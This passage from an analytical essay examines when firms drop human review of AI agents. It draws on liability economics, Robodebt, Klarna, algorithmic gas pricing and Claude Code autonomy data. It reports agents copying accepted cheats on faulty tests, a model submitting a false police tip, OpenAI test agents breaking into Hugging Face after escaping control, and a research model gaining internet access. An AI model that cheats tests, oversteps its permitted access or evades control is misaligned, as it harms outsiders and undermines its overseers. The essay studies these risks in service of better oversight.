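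Cheating could carry over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference was much smaller (39% against 32%). Starting a new agent for each task may therefore be an easy precaution.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors and no work was labeled "accepted". One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating didn't always carry over from one problem to the next.

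Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a firm can't assume that one company's models are always safer. Most of the experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna. The researcher planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task had a faulty test that made honest success impossible. The results are strong evidence that cheating can spread in these conditions, but they don't show how often the conditions arise at work.

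Warnings helped most when they came early. When an honest agent posted a message in a team chat naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, much as StrongDM keeps its scenarios where its coding agents can't see them. A firm could also delete rejected cheats from the shared file, though Vaid leaves to future research whether that would stop the copying.

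## When the firm's loss is small and society's is not

Knight Capital lost its own money when its router malfunctioned, so its owners had a strong reason to want better controls. Errors in many other automated decisions mostly hurt someone other than the deciding firm. The review test leaves out that harm because L includes only the firm's own loss per error.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to compile background checks that it sells to landlords. Reviewing each report would cost $4, including the cost of the delay, and would prevent errors in 1% of reports. When the agent confuses an applicant with a criminal who has the same name, the company refunds the landlord's $50 fee. The applicant loses the apartment and spends $4,950 on a hotel and a more expensive lease, so the error costs $5,000 in total.

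| Whose loss counts | Loss per error | Review saves, per report | Review costs, per report | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | $50 | $0.50 | $4 | drop review |
| Everyone's | $5,000 | $50 | $4 | keep review |

If the company sells a million reports a year, dropping review earns it $3.5 million and costs the applicants $49.5 million.

The company would keep review if each error cost it more than $400 ($4 / 0.01), which is only 8% of the whole harm, so courts don't have to catch every mistake. If one wronged applicant in ten recovered the $4,950, an average error would cost the company $545, and it would keep review. If only one in 20 did, an average error would cost about $298, and the company would drop review. Likewise, the charge in the two-firm game keeps both firms reviewing only if they actually pay it.

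### Harm that never reaches the firm

Applicants can't sue over an error they don't know about, and the landlord may choose another tenant without mentioning the report. Even if an applicant finds out, a lawyer may cost more than the $4,950 at stake. Thousands of applicants could share a lawyer in a class action, but only if the law gives them a claim and they can show that the company wronged them in a similar way.

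Other losses are spread too thinly for anyone to notice. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), by Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, measures what the race for speed in stock trading costs other investors. When news changes what a share is worth, fast traders race to buy or sell at the old price before whoever offered that price can withdraw it. The paper uses 43 days of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including those from traders who arrived too late. In the shares of a typical large company, there was a race about once a minute. Races most often lasted five to ten millionths of a second, though the average was longer, and the average prize was about £2.

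People who offer to trade protect themselves against these losses by offering slightly worse prices to everyone. The researchers estimated the cost at 0.0042% of the value traded, or 42 cents on a $10,000 trade. That is too little to sue over, but across the world's stock markets it comes to about $5 billion a year. The researchers extrapolated that total from one exchange in 2015, and part of it is a transfer from other investors to the winning traders. The loss to society is closer to what the traders spend on faster equipment to beat one another.

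Human review couldn't fix this, since every program in the race does what its owner wants. Budish has proposed that exchanges collect orders for a moment and settle them together in an auction, so that arriving a millionth of a second earlier is worth almost nothing.

### Firms too small to pay

A victim who wins in court can still go unpaid. Under limited liability, a company's shareholders can lose only what they invested. A large company can also run a risky agent through a subsidiary that owns very little.

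*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes the precautions a firm takes when it is "judgment proof," meaning that it couldn't pay everything it would owe for the harm it caused. A firm with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because it loses everything either way.

In symbols, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that care, and h is the harm. Society does best when x + p(x) × h is as small as possible. A firm with assets y considers only what it can lose, so, as Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) puts it, the firm minimizes

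x + p(x) × min(y, h)

Suppose an agent could cause a $10 million accident, and the firm that runs it can choose no checks, basic checks or thorough ones. The last three columns show the cost of the checks plus the average amount the firm would pay for accidents.

| Checks | Cost | Chance of accident | Firm with $100,000 | Firm with $1 million | Firm with $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $5,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
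| Basic | $20,000 | 2% | $22,000 | $40,000 | $220,000 |
| Thorough | $120,000 | 0.5% | $120,500 | $125,000 | $170,000 |

The smallest firm does best with no checks, the middle one with basic checks and the largest with thorough ones. Only the largest chooses what is best for society, because it can pay for all the damage an accident causes.

These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law required. This gives firms a stronger incentive to take care, because a careful firm escapes liability. If courts required thorough checks, any firm with more than $5 million would choose them, compared with about $6.7 million under strict liability. Neither rule gives a firm with $100,000 much incentive to take care.

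AI agents could make this problem more common. A company that made a million decisions a year used to need a large staff, and it usually had substantial assets. Two people using agents could make as many decisions while owning very little.

### Robodebt

A national government can usually pay what it owes, but an agency can still profit from its own mistakes. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's welfare agency used software to look for people who had received too much in benefits.

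Benefits depended on what a person earned in each two-week period, but the tax office usually had only one figure for what employers had paid them over a whole year. The software divided that figure by 26 and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported every two weeks. If the numbers differed, the agency asked the person to explain, which could mean finding payslips from several years earlier. If the person didn't reply or no longer had the payslips, the software used the average to calculate a debt.

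Suppose someone earned A$2,000 every two weeks for half a year, lost the job, and then correctly reported no income for the 13 two-week periods on benefits. The software would assign an income of A$1,000 to every period. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, it would calculate an overpayment of A$425 per period. The agency would demand A$5,525 that the person did not owe.

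Before Robodebt, staff investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. With the software, the agency sent as many as 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases staff used to handle in a year.

Under the review test, an agency that looked only at its own budget would not want those staff back. A false debt that someone paid counted as a saving, so L was negative. Review would have cost money and reduced the amount collected.

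The agency's feedback was just as misleading, because its accounts recorded the payment of a false debt in the same way as the payment of a real one. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled several times that an average could not prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish those rulings, and the agency neither appealed them nor changed its method. It stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, when it was about to concede a test case in the Federal Court.

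In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of that court said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people under the scheme and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It repaid that money, canceled the other debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, which averages less than A$300 a person. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Catherine Holmes, who led a Royal Commission into the scheme, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her 2023 report. The commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. It heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the agency pursued them for debts. Holmes referred several people for possible civil or criminal proceedings in a sealed chapter of the report.

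Staff who checked each debt would have caught many of the errors. But one lawyer with the power to stop the scheme in 2014 could have prevented nearly all of them, much as a check on one server could have saved Knight. Taxpayers paid for the compensation, so it did little to change the incentives of the people in charge.

### Outsiders harmed by agents in 2026

AI agents have also affected people who had nothing to do with them, so far on a much smaller scale. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic was testing on randomly selected web pages, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about this until Anthropic told them in October, almost 12 weeks later. They then found that the site had marked the tip as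 spam and never forwarded it.

If the tip had got through, detectives might have wasted days on it, and the victim's family might have had their hopes raised for nothing. Anthropic would have suffered little more than embarrassment. The police's own spam filter stopped the tip, not anything Anthropic had done.

The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". It doesn't name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so readers can't check that claim independently.

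A more serious case began earlier in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to a lawsuit that California filed in November. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the agents had also got into a customer's account at the cloud platform Modal.

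OpenAI said the incident didn't affect its products, its services or customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data. Hugging Face had to detect the intrusion, investigate it and work out which of its customers to contact. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

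California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

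These cases are good evidence that an agent's mistakes can harm strangers. But both companies were testing models, not running an ordinary business process without review, so the cases are little help in judging whether other firms have dropped review too early.

### Making the firm pay

The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. In terms of the review test, the state wants to raise OpenAI's L. It seeks court orders to change the company's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation.

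The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI would hardly notice. If misleading each of a million users counted separately, the total would be $5 billion. Either way, the penalties would go to the government, not to Hugging Face.

Suing the developer makes little sense if a small firm's agent caused the harm and the developer broke no law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would change that by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The applicant who lost the apartment might then be able to collect from the company that built the model, even if the background-check company could not pay.

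Shavell considers a similar remedy, making someone other than the injurer liable. It reduces risk if that party has money at stake and can control what the injurer does. A developer usually has the money but only partial control. It can train a model to report uncertain matches between names, but it can't make its customers' staff read the reports. Courts would also have to decide what "unintended" means when a firm gives an agent vague instructions. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so it won't settle these questions soon.

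Governments could instead require firms to insure their agents. Judgment-proof firms rarely buy enough insurance by choice. If the firm with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would cover losses the firm would never have had to pay.

How well compulsory insurance works depends largely on what insurers can observe. If the law required $10 million of coverage for the agent in the table, and insurers charged exactly the average loss and could see which checks a firm used, the premium would be $500,000 with no checks and $50,000 with thorough ones. Thorough checks would then be the cheapest option for every firm that could afford them, at $170,000 including the premium. If insurers couldn't see the checks, the firm would pay the same premium with or without them, so it would do none. Insurers that expected this would charge $500,000. The accident would be ten times as likely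 as with thorough checks, and more likely than if a firm with $1 million had bought no insurance.

Agents are in between. An insurer can confirm that an agent has a spending limit and ask for logs of what the agent did. But it would struggle to tell whether a reviewer had read a contract or just clicked "approve". A firm may also switch to a new model during the policy.

Some insurers would prefer not to cover AI at all. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. One reason is that AI errors can be correlated across firms. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 0.1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, totaling $10 million. If all the firms use the same model and fail together, it will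 pay nothing in most years, but each year it has a 0.1% chance of owing $10 billion, which few insurers could survive.

An exclusion can make a large firm more careful, because the firm can no longer pass the loss to an insurer. It has much less effect on how a judgment-proof firm behaves, and it can leave that firm's victims with nothing. Insurers could have more influence by covering only decisions that a person has reviewed, as many do in radiology. The background-check company would then lose its coverage if it dropped review, but that would matter to the company only if it had assets to lose or its customers insisted on insurance.

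### When liability blocks useful automation

Liability can also be too heavy. By the figures given earlier, Waymo's driverless taxis have had about three serious crashes in 271 million miles, and a human driver would cost about $1.67 a mile. If the company expected to pay more than about $150 million for each serious crash, it would save money by putting a driver in every car, even if preventing those crashes were the driver's only benefit. Or it might shut the service down, and passengers would go back to ordinary cars, which by Waymo's estimate crash far more often.

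Juries do make awards of that size. In 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system. One verdict doesn't show what an average crash would cost, but a company that can't predict the average may stay out of the market.

Even liability equal to the harm can lead a firm to shut down a useful agent if outsiders also benefit from it. Suppose an agent earns a firm $500,000 a year, saves other people $3 million without the firm being paid for it, and causes $1 million of harm. If the firm has to pay for all the harm, it loses $500,000 a year and switches the agent off. Society then loses the agent's net benefit of $2.5 million a year.

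Requirements to hold insurance or assets can also prevent worthwhile work. A firm whose agent would earn $300,000 a year could pay for thorough checks and a $50,000 premium and still gain $130,000. If insurers couldn't observe the checks and charged $500,000, the firm would have to give up the agent. A firm with only $30,000 in the bank couldn't pay even the lower premium if it were due before the agent had earned anything. This is one reason Shavell finds that the best minimum asset requirement is lower than the harm a firm might cause.

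A negligence rule offers some protection against excessive liability, because a firm that made the required checks owes nothing. But an applicant who loses an apartment because of a careful firm's mistake then gets no compensation. Courts would also have to decide which checks an agent needed, possibly years after the mistake, when the model that made it is no longer in use.

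## Is competition already pushing firms to delegate?

Competition may push firms to drop human review, even though liability gives them a reason to keep it. The growing use of agents doesn't show that competition is having this effect, because firms would also use more agents if agents became cheaper or better.

Two patterns would be better evidence of competitive pressure. The first is firms dropping review after their rivals do, even though their own agents are no more accurate than before. The second is firms dropping review where measured error rates show that it still saves more than it costs. The first is more informative because carelessness could explain the second equally well.

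The first pattern could appear even if firms were not responding to their rivals. Suppose 30% of firms whose rivals have dropped review do the same within a year, compared with 10% of other firms. A new model that was especially good at one industry's work could produce that gap, because every firm in the industry would get it at the same time. To isolate the effect of rivals, a researcher needs something that changed one firm's behavior without improving its competitors' agents.

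### Claude Code users who stop approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how much people let agents do alone. It draws on sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The auto-approved actions are fully automated, although a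 colleague may still review the finished code before customers use it.

One explanation for this trust is that the agent got better at its work. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Habit could also explain the rise. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests. Users may be reading the requests carefully and finding few problems, or they may be approving them without reading. New users may also take a while to change the default setting.

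Few users may have changed their behavior at all. The users in this comparison had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Suppose 20% of new users always auto-approve and the rest never do. If the first group is 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, 40% of the users who get there will auto-approve, even though no one has changed their behavior.

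The study has no data on users' competitors, so it can't show whether competition played a part. Even without competition, users would have good reason to stop approving individual actions. If reading a request takes ten seconds, it costs about $0.17 at $60 an hour. If reading prevents an error in 1% of actions, it is worthwhile only if the average error costs more than about $17. Undoing a bad edit usually costs less.

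Only 0.8% of the tool calls made by customers' agents appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. A Claude model made these classifications and sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none, so the researchers treat the 73% as an upper bound. They also couldn't see any review that customers did later. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and some of the riskiest seemed to be security tests rather than real work.

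People had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. That could mean people are delegating more than the agents' reliability justifies, but approving every action also becomes less practical as a task gets longer.

Anthropic argues that people delegate too little. It compares METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, nearly five hours, with the length of Claude Code's turns, which was about 42 minutes even at the 99.9th percentile. OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive make similar arguments, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, though all three companies sell AI.

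The comparison is weak because the model fails half the tasks of that length and, by the earlier estimate, is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about three minutes. In 42 minutes, an agent can do much more work than a person does in three, so some users may already be delegating more than an agent can do reliably. Whether this is a mistake depends on how well they check the results.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a later period, October 2025 to April 2026, but doesn't update the auto-approval rate. It analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. There was firm evidence of success in 28% to 33% of sessions with at least intermediate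 expertise, compared with 15% of novices' sessions.

People who delegate more also get better results, which suggests their trust is earned rather than reckless. But a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a session that goes well may make its user look more expert. The study also excludes automated runs with nobody typing, where full automation is most likely.

### German gas stations and their rivals

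A study of gas stations comes closer to the evidence needed, because it compares firms whose rivals did and didn't automate. German stations have had to report every price change to a public authority since 2013. Around 2017, pricing software that learns from past sales and rivals' prices became widely available to them. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) reports developers' claims that a large majority of their customers let the software set prices without human intervention.

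Nobody published a list of the stations that used it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set prices, such as changing its price more times a day or responding faster to competitors, crude oil prices or the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes happened within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

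Stations that adopted the software might have differed from other stations in ways that also affected their profits, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of whether headquarters was promoting it, since that decision is unlikely to depend on who manages any one station.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) estimated that adopting pricing algorithms raised gas stations' margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15%. It found no such gain for stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%.

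In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) report that in markets with two stations, the average margin rose by 3.2 cents a liter, or 38%, when both adopted the software, but didn't change when only one did. For a station selling three million liters a year, the increase is worth €96,000. It began about a year after both had adopted, and stations in these markets became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately. The software may have learned that cutting prices doesn't pay when the other station follows at once. The researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any of the companies.

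This is good evidence that automated pricing can weaken competition at drivers' expense, but much weaker evidence about why stations adopted the software. If a station earns more from the software once its rival has it too, each adoption gives the next station a stronger reason to follow. But the researchers didn't test whether stations followed their rivals. Many adopted soon after the software went on sale, and support from headquarters may have mattered more than whether a nearby rival had adopted it.

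The incentives also differ from those in the earlier two-firm game, because here both stations gain when both automate. Competition could have forced the second station to automate only if the first had taken profit from it, and the two stations' average margin can't show whether that happened.

Gas pricing is also a poor guide to open-ended work. Prices are numbers in a standard format, and stations change them often and can correct a bad one within minutes.

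### Klarna's return to people

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, is a better test of whether customers punish a firm for delegating too much. In 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service workers. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given cost too much weight and the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

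Klarna's first step back from automation was a pilot with only two new human agents, who could log in and work remotely, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). Klarna had never stopped using people and still had a few thousand outsourced agents. CX Today's *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service*, which cites Business Insider, reports that the company also moved marketing, engineering and legal staff into customer service.

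By November 2025, Klarna's assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025). But the company's quarterly spending on customer service and operations had risen from $42 million to $50 million in a year. Revenue grew faster, so this spending fell from about 5.9% of revenue to 5.5%. Service cost per transaction had already dropped from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025, CX Dive reported separately.

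Klarna has continued in both directions since then. *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in February 2026 that the company was hiring enthusiastic customers part-time, with AI handling basic service and people handling the rest. Siemiatkowski still expected the workforce to shrink from more than 3,000 to below 2,000 by 2030. Klarna spent $58 million on customer service and operations in the second quarter, up from $51 million a year earlier (Klarna, 2026). Third-quarter revenue rose 12% (Retail-News, *Payment*, 2026) to $1.01 billion, though profits missed expectations (wallstreetONLINE, *Klarna wächst rasant*, 2026).

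These figures show no clear sign that customers punished Klarna. Active users grew 32% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and Klarna said satisfaction hadn't fallen after it introduced the assistant. That claim is hard to reconcile with Siemiatkowski's remark about quality. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained about generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle more complicated questions.

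But growth in the total number of customers could easily hide the loss of existing ones. Klarna's *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026) reports average revenue per active customer of $33.70. At that rate, losing 1.8 million customers for a year would cost Klarna as much in revenue as the $60 million saving. Those customers would be only 1.6% of the 114 million it had in late 2025, so Klarna could lose them and still report rapid growth. A manager would therefore have to ask departing customers why they left.

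Investors seem to have pushed Klarna toward automation at least as much as its rivals did. Klarna's valuation fell from $45.6 billion to $6.7 billion in 2022, and it was cutting costs and preparing to sell shares to the public when it turned to AI. Leggett wondered how far the company had managed its savings with the share sale in mind. Klarna (2026) tells investors that its headcount has fallen 49% since late 2022 while revenue has risen 104%. This somewhat supports Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that investors will favor companies that depend less on people.

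The mistake was also much easier to correct than a bad long-term contract. Most questions were simple and repetitive, unhappy customers could complain within minutes, and Klarna could put people back on the phones.

### What firms say about removing review

There is little direct evidence of why firms remove review. The OpenAI team that merged code nobody had read said it did so because waiting set it back a lot and corrections took little effort, which would apply even without competitors. Most engineering leaders in Undo's survey said they were releasing software no faster, so if their teams had skipped careful reading of AI-generated code to keep up with competitors, they had gained little from it.

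Surveys of AI spending are even less direct evidence. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports an IBM survey in which only one AI project in four delivered the promised return. Companies' fear of falling behind might explain that figure, but so might excessive optimism about a new technology.

Finance offers some evidence that competition is not pushing firms strongly to delegate. Banks and payment companies compete hard, but *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* argues that they are adopting agents more slowly than the technology warrants, because there is no agreed way to measure an agent's reliability. At the Singaporean bank DBS, agents draft credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. The payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes a week, all after human review. If each review takes half an hour,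 Stripe needs about 650 hours of review a week, or about 16 full-time reviewers, which a large company can easily afford.

The same paper describes firms delegating to agents faster than they can measure what they have delegated. Many financial institutions struggle to say which agents they are running and what those agents are allowed to do. At the American bank BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents. With that many people involved, a bank could lose track of its agents even if it had no competitors.

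### Pauses at AI companies

AI developers compete fiercely, but some have still chosen to slow down. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's November publication *Managing frontier AI risk*. Axios had reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks.

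OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. These decisions concerned training and releasing models, not letting an agent sign a contract, but they show a company accepting delays despite competition.

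Legal pressure only partly explains the two pauses and the shelved release. California sued OpenAI on November 16, after all three, so the suit can't have caused them, though OpenAI may well have expected legal trouble after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The federal bills Transformer described in December, which would let the government block dangerous models, have not become law.

Fear of loss could have been enough to make a developer pause. Suppose each day of delay costs the company $20 million, so an 11-day pause costs $220 million. If an escaped model could cost the company $10 billion, the pause is worthwhile for the company if it lowers the chance of an escape by at least 2.2 percentage points. If the company would bear only $1 billion of the damage and others the rest, the pause has to lower the chance by at least 22 percentage points.

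Competition can also encourage restraint, because business customers may avoid a developer whose models have a reputation for deception. OpenAI hasn't published anything that would distinguish this commercial motive from a concern for safety.

The pauses were short, which weakens them as evidence against competitive pressure. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April because of the model's hacking ability, then released a model of the same class to the public in June with added safeguards. In February, Anthropic had also dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The organizers of a critical statement, which The Next Web covered in November, cited that decision. It is easier for a company to pause for 11 days than to promise to stop for as long as necessary while its rivals continue. Stronger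 evidence of restraint would be a developer that held back a model for a year while competitors took its customers.
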